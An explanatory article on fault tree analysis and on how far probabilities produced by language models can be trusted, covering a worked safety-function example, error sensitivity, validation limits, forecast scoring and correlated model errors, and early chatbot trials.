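# Can probabilities generated by language models be trusted in safety analysis?

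## What a top event probability is and how a language model produces one

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how an engineered system can fail and how likely the failure is. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, dates it to 1961, when engineers used it to look for potential faults in a missile launch control system. It is now one of the most common methods in nuclear safety and many other branches of engineering. An analyst starts with one failure of the whole system, identifies what could cause it, and does the same for each cause, stopping at failures simple enough that data exist for them, such as a valve that does not close. Once each of these simple failures has a probability, the analyst can calculate the probability of the system failure.

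Engineers now ask large language models (programs like ChatGPT that write text and code on request) to do parts of this work, and sometimes to give just the final number. The model may produce that number through a proper calculation or without any calculation, and the number looks the same either way.

### From basic events to the top event

The top event is the system failure at the top of the fault tree. Basic events are the failures at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. An AND gate's output event occurs only if all its input events occur, and an OR gate's output event occurs if any of its input events does.

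AND and OR gates are easy to mix up because engineers usually describe a system by what has to work, while a fault tree describes what has to fail. *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026) covers the two standard cases. A flow path with several components in series works only if every component works, so any one failure disables it and the components go under an OR gate. A plant that has redundant cooling trains and needs only one loses cooling only if all of them fail, so the trains go under an AND gate.

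Suppose two failures A and B are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one leaves the chance of the other unchanged. Then the gates have these formulas:

- AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR gate: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The subtraction in the OR formula avoids double-counting the case where both components fail. If two components each fail once in a hundred demands, an AND gate gives 0.0001 and an OR gate gives 0.0199. Redundancy therefore looks extremely effective in the calculation, entirely because the AND formula multiplies the two probabilities. If the failures are not independent, the AND formula becomes P(A) × P(B given A), and P(B given A) can be far larger than P(B).

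In a small fault tree, one can calculate the top event probability by working upwards gate by gate. This method is invalid when a basic event, such as the loss of a shared power supply, feeds more than one gate, because the outputs of those gates are not independent. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) defines a fault tree as a graph in which one event may have several parents, so it need not be a tree in the mathematical sense.

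Many solvers, the conventional programs that compute top event probabilities, therefore work from minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if no smaller combination within it is also enough. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) formally writes Φ(C) = 1 if the failures in the set C cause the top event, and Φ(C) = 0 if they do not. C is then a minimal cut set when Φ(C) = 1 and Φ(C′) = 0 for every proper subset C′ of C. Standard fault trees contain no negations, so further failures never make a failed system work again, and the list of minimal cut sets captures the whole logic of the tree.

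The probability of one cut set, again assuming independence, is the product of the probabilities of its basic events:

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The top event occurs if at least one cut set does. To get its exact probability, a solver would add up all the cut sets, subtract the overlap of every pair, add back the overlap of every three, and so on. Seven cut sets already give 127 terms, and models of typical size can produce millions of cut sets, according to Smith, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8*, the technical reference for the solver of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In practice solvers settle for an upper bound, and there are two common ones:

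Q(top) ≤ 1 − (1 − Q₁)(1 − Q₂)…(1 − Qₘ) ≤ Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₘ

The middle expression is the minimal cut set upper bound, which SAPHIRE uses by default. The plain sum on the right is the rare event approximation. Smith and colleagues try both on a tree with two cut sets, {A, B, C} and {A, D}. Events A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, so the cut sets have probabilities 0.07 and 0.04. Their sum is 0.11, the minimal cut set upper bound is 0.107, and the exact answer is 0.096. Both approximations are too high because A belongs to both cut sets. For real safety equipment, the probabilities are so small that the gap usually hardly matters.

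### A worked example

Jahanian applies this to a safety instrumented function, an automatic protection that sits idle until a hazard appears. It has three sensors (S1, S2, S3), a logic solver (L1, a small safety controller), a relay (R1) and two valves (V1, V2). Two paths can detect the hazard. One uses S1, S2 and L1, and the other uses S3 and R1. A path fails if any of its components fails. The function fails if both detection paths fail, or if both valves fail to act.

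Before any gate can be calculated, each component needs a probability of being unavailable when needed. The calculation depends on how the component fails. If a valve sticks without anyone noticing, it stays stuck until the next test, which is on average about half a test interval later. Its probability of being unavailable is therefore approximately the failure rate times the test interval, divided by two. For a valve with a failure rate of 1.5E-6 per hour (1.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.5 in a million) and a test every 8,760 hours, this approximation gives 6.57E-3. Jahanian's full formula, which also allows for eight hours of repair, gives 6.553E-3. The relay's faults show up immediately, so it is unavailable only during repair, and its probability is roughly the failure rate times the eight-hour repair time.

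| Basic event | Failure rate per hour | How faults come to light | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, S2, S3 | 5.0E-8 | Test every four years | 8.759E-4 each |
| L1 | None; fixed probability | No test or repair in the model | 5.600E-4 |
| R1 | 6.0E-8 | Immediately | 4.800E-7 |
| V1, V2 | 1.5E-6 | Test every year | 6.553E-3 each |

Finding the cut sets is a matter of substitution. Start with the top event and keep replacing each gate by its inputs. For an AND gate, write the inputs side by side in the same row. For an OR gate, give each input a row of its own. The top gate here is an OR, so it yields one row for detection and one for the valves. The valve row turns into {V1, V2} in a single step. The detection row holds two OR gates, with three inputs and two inputs, and it spreads into six pairs. That makes seven minimal cut sets:

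| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| V1, V2 | 4.29E-5 |
| S1, S3 | 7.67E-7 |
| S2, S3 | 7.67E-7 |
| L1, S3 | 4.90E-7 |
| S1, R1 | 4.20E-10 |
| S2, R1 | 4.20E-10 |
| L1, R1 | 2.69E-10 |

The minimal cut set upper bound gives a top event probability of 4.497E-5, or about one failure in 22,000 demands. No basic event appears twice in this tree, so the gate-by-gate method is also valid, and it gives the same result to four significant figures.

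The two valves contribute about 95% of the total, and the other five components together contribute roughly 2E-6. A mistake about a valve would therefore carry over almost fully into the result, while a mistake about a sensor would barely affect it.

### What people use the number for

Engineers use figures like this one to decide whether a design is good enough. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For functions that rarely have to act, level 3 requires an average probability of failure on demand from 1E-4 up to 1E-3, and level 4, the strictest, from 1E-5 up to 1E-4. Jahanian's function would fall in level 4 based on its probability alone, but the standard also has requirements for design, data and software tools. The calculation also shows where spending money would help. Testing the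 valves twice a year would roughly halve the probability for each and cut the pair's contribution to about a quarter of its current value, while better sensors would change the result almost not at all.

Nuclear regulators do the same on a much larger scale in probabilistic risk assessment. An analyst can use the software SAPHIRE to model how a plant responds to an initial upset, estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged, and identify the main contributors to that damage.

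Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) warn in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the Commission's textbook on the method, that the decision comes directly from the model of the system, so if the model is grossly wrong, the decision will be too. They call a decision good if it turns out well, and correct if the information available at the time supported it, whatever the outcome. Only the second standard is of much use for rare failures. A plant whose top event probability of 4.5E-5 is badly wrong will most likely run for years without any sign of the error, so trust in the number has to come from how it was produced.

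### The four things a figure rests on

A top event probability depends on the tree's logic, on the input data, on the assumptions about dependence, and on the arithmetic.

The logic is a claim about the physical system. Jahanian's valves sit under an AND gate because either one can contain the hazard alone, and someone has to know the plant to establish that. The data are the failure rates, repair times and test intervals, including whether anyone actually tests the valves every year.

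Dependence is easier to overlook because the diagram may not show it. Jahanian gets 4.29E-5 by multiplying the two valve probabilities, which treats the valves as independent. But the valves are identical and on the same schedule, so a bad batch of seals or a botched maintenance job could disable both. The example tree has no basic event for such a common cause failure.

Arithmetic is the best understood of the four, although the result still depends slightly on the method. In a second example, a gas leak whose tree contains a NOT gate, Jahanian gives each of four failures a probability of 0.05 and runs the tree through several standard methods. The answers range from 2.494E-3 to 2.625E-3, a spread of about 5%. Smith and colleagues warn that when a cut set's probability Q is around 1E-15, the computer rounds 1 − Q to exactly 1, and the "upper bound" can be too low. Engineers know about these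 problems and the programs have settings for them, but there is no comparable setting for a valve missing from the tree.

### Four ways a language model can be behind the number

A language model can supply all four of these things, or some, or leave no trace of any.

| What the language model does | Tree's logic | Basic event probabilities | Dependence | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the figure outright | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
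| Calculates in text | User or model | User or model | User or model | Model |
| Writes a tree for a solver, with data from people | Model | People | Mostly people | Solver |
| Writes a tree for a solver and fills in the probabilities | Model | Model | Model or people | Solver |

A language model can state a probability directly. *Modeling Dynamic Risk Perception Using Large Language Model (LLM) Agents* (2025) built an agent on ChatGPT 4o and gave it background on an industrial site from a US Chemical Safety Board investigation report. The study then revealed the warning signs that preceded the accident, one at a time. After each sign, the agent gave a probability of a major accident between 0 and 1, with a short rationale. Across 90 reports, the probability rose by an average of 8 percentage points per warning sign. The paper describes this as Bayesian updating, the revision of a probability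 as evidence arrives. But the study set up the agent purely through conversation and didn't specify any of the probabilistic links between events, so an engineer who doubts a figure of 0.56 can read the rationale but has no calculation to check.

A language model may give a top event probability even when it has no means of deriving one. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025), a study of systems engineering documents written by language models, lists "unsubstantiated estimates" among the ways they fail. In one case the model gave a system a higher unit cost than an F-35 fighter, apparently because it had confused the price of one unit with that of a whole development programme. An engineer would probably notice that error, but a wrong failure probability of 3E-5 would not look obviously wrong.

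A language model can state a probability after several rounds of estimates instead of in reply to a single prompt. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapts the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation in which specialists give separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's arguments, and revise. In this version, a language model plays both the panel of experts, usually five with different personas, and the mediator who writes the summary. The final answer combines the estimates the model states in the last round, for example by averaging them. This process leaves a record of reasons and revisions that a single prompt would not.

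**Calculating in text.** The user supplies a tree, or asks for one, and the model calculates the top event probability in its written answer. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models without extended reasoning did very poorly at multiplication and division. Reasoning models did better, but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens (word fragments) on a single calculation. Jahanian's small tree needs about twenty such calculations once the component probabilities are known. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found that accuracy fell by about 43% on average as arithmetic procedures lengthened from 5 steps to 95, and that models rarely recovered from a wrong first answer.

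The remedy is to have a computer do the arithmetic. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) reports a pooled accuracy of 38.4% when models worked through problems in text and 95.0% when they wrote a Python program for a computer to run. The tests include very small models, so the best current models can probably do better than 38.4% unaided, but there is little reason to rely on that when a solver is available. A program cannot check that it is solving the right problem. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about all such tool use, noting that the computed result is exact but depends on translating the question correctly into code. For a fault tree, the logic, the data and the dependence assumptions therefore remain as doubtful as before.

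**Writing the tree for a solver.** In *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024) of the French utility EDF considered two uses of AI. The first was to ask a specially trained AI directly about the risks of an installation, but they wrote that a regulator would want substantial justification before basing any decision on its answer. They preferred the less disruptive option of having a language model write the fault tree. Engineers think of a fault tree as a drawing, but it can also be written as structured text with strict syntax, much like computer code, which language models can write. People can then read the tree, correct it and run it through the solver they already trust.

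Kim and Kim (2026), in *Automated Fault Tree Generation with a Constraint Driven Large Language Model*, built a working version for South Korean nuclear plants. The user gives a customised GPT model the piping diagram, a written description of the system, a list of failure modes, the basic event probabilities and the grouping of components for common cause failure. The model works out the failure relationships and writes a file for AIMS-PSA, a commercial solver, which computes the top event probability. Fixed rules require OR gates for parts in series and AND gates for parts in parallel. Other rules set the file format, including the number of lines per event, because a small formatting error can stop the solver from importing the file. The model therefore produces the logic from data and assumptions about dependence that mostly come from people.

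Kim and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory give the model a smaller role. It extracts functions, configurations, systems, components and failure modes from a description, choosing the failure modes from a ready-made list. An analyst then adds what is missing and removes what is wrong, and conversion rules turn the approved version into a fault tree. Reviewing before the conversion helps because a missing pump is much easier to notice in a list of pumps than among thousands of cut sets.

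Many basic events have no failure data, so analysts may be tempted to have a language model estimate the missing probabilities. Lorenz and Fritz intend their panels for this use. The panels estimate one quantity at a time, and the estimates can then be used in a fault tree or a similar model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the idea to harm caused with the help of AI systems. A language model estimates probabilities for the individual steps, and a Bayesian network, a diagram of events with explicit probabilistic links, combines them into a yearly probability of at least one successful incident. The network contains fragments of fault trees, and the researchers chose it over plain trees partly because it can represent dependence between events.

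The final figure in such a case comes from a real calculation, so readers can easily trust it more than its inputs justify. If a language model had supplied the 6.553E-3 for Jahanian's valves, the solver would still have squared it and returned 4.29E-5, with the same number of digits and nothing to show where the input came from.

### Calibration and repeatability

Two words come up constantly in claims that a model's numbers are reliable, and they mean very different things.

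Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives many events a probability of 10% each, about one in ten should happen. Checking this requires both cases where the event happened and cases where it didn't. The 90 Chemical Safety Board reports cannot provide both, because they all describe incidents that took place, and there is no comparable set of sites where similar warning signs led to nothing. Lorenz and Fritz have a similar problem because the quantities they care about have no observable true value. They test calibration on related quantities that do have one, and treat failure as disqualifying. Passing is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how closely the test quantities resemble the ones they care about.

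Repeatability is the degree to which the same request yields the same answer. It is much easier to measure than correctness. Kim and Kim ran their system in 20 independent sessions and got identical quantification results each time. A tool without repeatability is hard to use because the engineer can't tell which answer to believe. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong. If a model left the same pump out of the fault tree in all 20 sessions, the solver would compute the same wrong probability each time.

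## Which parts of a small probability can be checked

A reviewer can check some parts of a top event probability far better than others. A pump missing from the fault tree, for example, is much harder to catch than a wrong sum.

The arithmetic is easy to check. Jahanian's safety function has seven components, each of which either works or has failed, so the whole function has 2⁷ = 128 possible states. A short program can calculate the exact probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of the states in which the function fails. A fault tree with thousands of basic events has too many states to list, but an analyst can still run it through a second solver and compare the results.

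An engineer can check the logic against the design by reading the minimal cut sets, each of which is a set of components whose joint failure makes the function fail. If someone put Jahanian's two valves under an OR gate by mistake, the cut set {V1, V2} would turn into {V1} and {V2}, and anyone who knows that either valve can contain the hazard alone would object. This works less well for large models, where reviewers start with the most probable cut sets. They will see a cut set that a mistake has made far too probable, but are likely to miss one that a mistake has made far too improbable or left out. The review is therefore worst at catching errors that make a plant look safer than it is.

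Input data should be traceable to records. Jahanian's valve failure rate of 1.5E-6 per hour corresponds to one failure in about 76 years of operation, so somebody must have observed many valves for a long time. Three failures in two million valve-hours would give that rate. A reviewer could ask who counted the failures and on what kind of valve, but would have no record to check if a language model had generated the rate without a source.

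Nobody can prove that a risk model is complete. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes completeness uncertainty as doubt about whether a model covers all the phenomena associated with the system. A reviewer can show that a model is incomplete by finding a missing failure, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is complete, because there is no master list of everything that can go wrong. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) adds that analysts often derive a reliability model directly from the design, so the model also leaves out whatever the specification omits. Even a mathematical proof has this limitation, since it applies to a formal description of the product, which may not match the real thing.

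### How far each error moves the answer

The valves contribute 4.294E-5 of the safety function's 4.497E-5, and the detection side contributes about 2.03E-6. Holding the detection side fixed and changing one thing about the valves at a time shows how much an error matters.

Start with the wrong gate. Under an OR gate, the valves contribute:

2 × 6.553E-3 − (6.553E-3)² = 1.306E-2

Adding the detection side gives 1.307E-2, about 290 times the original figure. The function would fail once in 77 demands instead of once in 22,000, and would drop from safety integrity level 4 to level 1. For two identical components, the OR result is roughly 2/q times the AND result, where q is each component's probability of failure. A gate error therefore changes the result by a larger factor when the components are more reliable. With valves ten times as reliable, the same mistake would change the valves' contribution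 by a factor of about 3,000.

Next, suppose that 5% of each valve's failures have a common cause, such as bad seals. The shared part then behaves like a single component, and only the other 95% gets the benefit of redundancy:

- Shared failures: 0.05 × 6.553E-3 = 3.277E-4
- Separate failures: (0.95 × 6.553E-3)² = 3.876E-5
- Total with the detection side: 3.684E-4

That is about eight times the original. Even if only 0.7% of valve failures were shared, the result would double, and 1% would push the function out of level 4. Distinguishing 1% from zero would require very good data.

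Finally, if the valves fail three times as often as the data indicate, at 4.5E-6 per hour, Jahanian's formula for a component with hidden faults gives each valve a failure probability of 1.949E-2 (slightly less than triple, because a valve that has already failed can't fail again before the next test). The pair contributes (1.949E-2)² = 3.798E-4, and the total is 3.818E-4, or 8.5 times the original. The error is roughly squared because the valves are identical, so the same error affects both. Tripling the failure rate of all three sensors instead would raise the total by only 29%.

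The error from leaving an event out of the tree has no natural upper limit. For example, the tree might have no event for maintenance crews bypassing the whole function and forgetting to restore it, even if this leaves the function off for one demand in a thousand.

| Change | Top event probability | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.497E-5 | 1 |
| Failure rate of all three sensors tripled | 5.82E-5 | 1.3 |
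| 5% of valve failures shared | 3.68E-4 | 8.2 |
| Valve failure rate tripled | 3.82E-4 | 8.5 |
| Forgotten bypass, probability 1E-3 | 1.04E-3 | 23 |
| Valves under OR instead of AND | 1.31E-2 | 290 |

The wrong gate causes the largest error here, but it is the mistake an engineer with the piping diagram is most likely to notice. The bypass and the shared seals are more worrying because they may not be on the diagram.

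### The chance that the tree itself is wrong

A solver's answer holds only if the tree is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, build this into the probability. With X for the accident and A for a sound argument, an analysis provides P(X given A), while the decision depends on

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

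The same formula works for the valves. If a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that they really belong under an OR gate, the probability of failure is

0.99 × 4.497E-5 + 0.01 × 1.307E-2 = 1.75E-4

which is almost four times the solver's answer. A chance of 1 in 290 would be enough to double it.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed tree might just as well overstate the risk as understate it, but they point out that when the stated probability is tiny, practically any other value is higher. They also collect evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, and roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors. From the hospital data, they take one in a thousand as a reasonable guess for the chance of a slip in a simple calculation. A solver removes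 most slips of that kind but does not correct a wrong gate in the tree.

Even a perfect track record leaves a substantial chance of failure if it is short. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. For someone who starts with no opinion about the method, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a language model has written 20 fault trees, all correct, the chance that the next one is wrong is therefore 1/22, or about 4.5%. Reducing that to 1 in 290 would take 288 correct trees in a row, all similar enough to the next one to be evidence about it.

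### Why experience rarely settles the matter

The obvious alternative is to run the system and count failures. If the probability of failure per demand is p and the demands are independent, the chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. A hundred demands without a failure support a claim that p is at most about 3%. Supporting a claim of 4.5E-5 takes 3 / 4.5E-5, or about 67,000, failure-free demands. If the hazard appears once a year, that means 67,000 years of operation, or 67 years at each of a thousand identical plants. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 105,000 demands.

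Testing can expose gross errors much sooner. About 230 demands without a failure would be enough to reject the probability of 1.3E-2 that results from the wrong gate. Testing single components is also feasible, which is partly why fault trees exist. About 460 tests without a failure would support the probability for one valve. But the tree then multiplies the two valve probabilities, assuming that the valves fail independently. Supporting the claim that both fail together only 4.3 times in 100,000 without that assumption would take about 70,000 joint tests, which nobody has done.

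Even the 67,000 is optimistic. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists the conditions for estimating a failure probability from test results in this simple way: the test demands must occur with the same frequencies as in real use, someone must judge correctly whether each response was a failure, the outcomes must be independent, and the system must stay unchanged. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines independence for a nuclear plant's protection system. It concludes that an assessment that assumes independence can be extremely optimistic, because software with an undesirably high failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests.

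Littlewood and Strigini made the classic version of this argument about software. Civil aircraft rules asked for fewer than 1E-9 catastrophic failures per hour, and the two authors wanted to know what could justify believing such a number. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing and the observer has no prior opinion about it. On their analysis, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

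t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After any period without failure, there is an even chance that the program will run for as long again without failing. To give even odds on another billion hours, an observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Prior belief can make up for a shorter test only if it is already very strong. In another example, the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours and the tests last a thousand hours. The observer practically has to believe that the program meets the goal before the tests begin.

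They then considered other grounds for such a belief, including good development practice, models built up from the reliability of parts, and formal proof. Combining these supports stronger claims than any one alone, but they judged the combination still fell well short of the most extreme requirements. Their subject was design faults in software, which are harder to characterise than worn valves. But a fault tree is also a model built up from parts, so their doubts about such models apply to it too.

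Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and they reject the common reading of it as a fixed value of around 1E-4 or 1E-5. For example, faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical, which shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the rule for recognising a failure were right. They also say they would now put more weight on confidence, meaning how sure one is that the probability lies below a stated bound.

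Later work uses prior evidence without requiring a complete prior belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a probability that the failure rate lies in a certain range. The method then considers every complete prior that fits those statements and reports the least favourable result.

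A small calculation shows what this can gain. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before testing that the safety function fails in at most 1E-5 of demands, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails in at most 4.5E-5. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at 1E-5 and the other 10% just above 4.5E-5. Failure-free testing has to raise the odds from 9 to 1 up to 19 to 1, and this takes

ln(19/9) / (4.5E-5 − 1E-5) ≈ 21,000 demands

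That is about a third of 67,000. But if the assessor is only 90% sure that the failure probability is no higher than 4.5E-5, the least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% just above that value, and failure-free testing, however long, is not guaranteed to raise the 90%. The gain depends entirely on the initial belief, so a language model's fault tree could contribute only if someone already had good reason to trust the tree.

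Engineers can also limit the harm while they gather evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for self-driving cars in which a small early deployment limits the risk, and safe operation justifies each expansion. The evidence builds up quickly because cars drive every day, but it would build up far more slowly for a safety function that acts once a year.

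### Why forecast scores hardly notice rare failures

Instead of testing the plant, one could test the language model, by collecting many of its probabilities and scoring them against what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, works out the case where an event has a constant probability p and two forecasters always give f₁ and f₂. The expected difference between their scores simplifies to

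(f₂ − p)² − (f₁ − p)²

Suppose the true probability of an event is 1E-5. If one forecaster says 1E-5 and another says 1E-3, which is 100 times too high, their expected Brier scores differ by (9.9E-4)², or about 1E-6. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, scored three chatbots on 568 forecasting questions and got Brier scores from 0.161 to 0.183. The difference between the highest and lowest of those scores is more than 20,000 times the difference between the two forecasters.

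The score can even rank the worse forecast higher. In one of Jewson's examples, where an event happens once in a thousand trials, a forecaster who calls it impossible gets a better expected score than one who says 1 in 400. Jewson prefers a score based on the likelihood or its logarithm, which gives the worst possible mark to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. This removes the preference for zero, but no score can make up for a lack of events. With 300 questions whose true probability is 1E-3, there is a 74% chance that none of the events occurs.

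Scoring rare events together with ordinary questions makes skill on the rare events even harder to detect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the coin flips scores 0.125, where lower is better. One with no skill on the rare events and moderate skill on the coin flips scores about 0.1. Failures with a probability of 1E-5 would affect the score far less than the 5% events do. Earthquake forecasting has the same problem, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends working out in advance whether the expected amount of data could separate the forecasts at all.

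### Why agreement is weak evidence

If a probability can't be checked against outcomes, a matching answer from the same model or a different one helps only if the two answers don't always share the same errors. By the AND formula, two checks that each miss a particular fault 10% of the time will both miss it 1% of the time if their misses are independent. If the second check always misses what the first one misses, both miss the fault 10% of the time and the second check adds nothing.

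Engineers faced this problem long before language models. One way to protect against software faults is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions won't fail together. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments found that this helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. Teams make similar mistakes. Some inputs are also harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

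Repeated runs of one language model seem to be much closer to the useless case. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. They split each error, in powers of ten, into a part that all of a model's answers to the question share and a part that varies from run to run. The shared part made up 0.906 of the variance (ρ) for the median model. The number of independent answers that N runs are worth is

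N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

which for thirty runs gives 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

Discussion between copies of a model didn't help either. Three rounds of debate cut the spread within a team by 93% but left the shared error practically unchanged. This is a concern for simulated expert panels like those of Lorenz and Fritz, because a panel can converge without getting closer to the truth. The models in this experiment were small, with extended reasoning switched off, and the questions weren't about failure probabilities, so the exact figures may not carry over to the best current systems.

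More capable models can have the same problem. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, sampled GPT-4.1 50 times on each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Agreement predicted correctness for every model Ding tested, but not well. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models made few mistakes on a law school admission test, but usually repeated them in all five samples. These models are accurate enough that agreement among their samples usually accompanies a right answer, but it doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

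Asking another company's model gives a somewhat more independent answer than asking the same model again. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the errors of single answers from different models correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model.

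Multiple-choice tests don't have that complication, and their results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. Training on similar text is a plausible reason for these shared errors, but none of these results isolates the cause.

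Disagreement between runs is more useful than agreement. If two runs produce different cut sets for the same system, at least one is wrong, and an engineer knows to check the cut sets that differ.

### Which of these limits apply to people too

Most of these limits also apply to probabilities estimated by people. The 3/n rule applies to any probability, and human analysts can't prove that a fault tree is complete or observe enough rare failures to check their estimates. They have also been overconfident. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a large reactor study in the 1970s greatly improved fault tree methods but presented its very low accident probabilities with more confidence than its limited data justified. A later review committee praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible".

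Human error probabilities are hard for anyone to estimate because data are scarce. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, used synthetic data that imitate a regulator's database. The upper end of the plausible range for an error probability was usually 1.9 to 3.6 times the lower end, but it could reach 5 to 10 times where fewer than three data entries covered the relevant conditions.

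Human analysts also disagree with one another. In a European project described by Lauridsen and colleagues, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. They differed widely on how often particular accidents would happen, though the teams that used probabilities largely agreed on the ranking. *Benchmark risk analysis models*, a Dutch study, compares five sets of tools on an imaginary plant. The results were largely within a factor of ten of each other, but differed more where the method was less firmly established. Prescribed methods evidently make analysts' results more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

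People still have some advantages. The seven teams visited the ammonia plant and questioned its staff, which is how an analyst might learn about a bypass that crews forget to restore. Their disagreement also gave some indication of the uncertainty. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between teams, so a reader with only one team's report would have badly underestimated the uncertainty. Kim and Kim's 20 identical runs have no such spread, so they can't be used to estimate how far a different analyst's tree would have been from theirs.

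## Early trials of chatbots writing fault trees

Published trials of chatbots writing fault trees go back to at least 2024. The engineers who ran them mostly used ordinary commercial chatbots and chose systems small enough to check by hand. Those chatbots are now well out of date, but their mistakes are still worth knowing because a solver would have accepted most of them without reporting an error.

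### A system that needs two of three components

Rychkov and colleagues, the EDF researchers who favoured having a language model write the fault tree, tried this on a system that has three components and needs at least two of them working. They asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot for the tree in OpenPSA, an open text format for exchanging risk models between programs. They believe the experiment was possible only because the format is open and the model's training data therefore apparently included some examples of it.

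The system has three components, A, B and C, and fails if any two of them fail. The correct tree therefore has three minimal cut sets: {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. Copilot left out one of these pairs. In other attempts it produced a system with four components, or one that needs only one working component.

To see how much this matters, suppose that each component fails with probability 0.01, independently of the others. Adding up the cut sets gives:

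| Tree | Calculation | Top event probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 × 0.01² | 3E-4 |
| One pair missing | 2 × 0.01² | 2E-4 |
| System survives on one component | 0.01³ | 1E-6 |

The last misreading makes the result 300 times too low. A fourth component could raise or lower the result, to about 6E-4 if three of the four have to work or about 4E-6 if two are enough.

The missing pair lowers the result by only a third if the components are equally reliable, but the error can be much larger if they aren't. Suppose the missing pair is {B, C}, and that B and C each fail with probability 0.1 while A fails with probability 0.001. The correct total is 0.0102, but the faulty tree gives 0.0002, about 50 times too low. The faulty tree also has A in both of its cut sets, so an engineer who trusted it would conclude that the system can't fail as long as A works, and might spend the maintenance budget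 on A even though it is the component least likely to fail.

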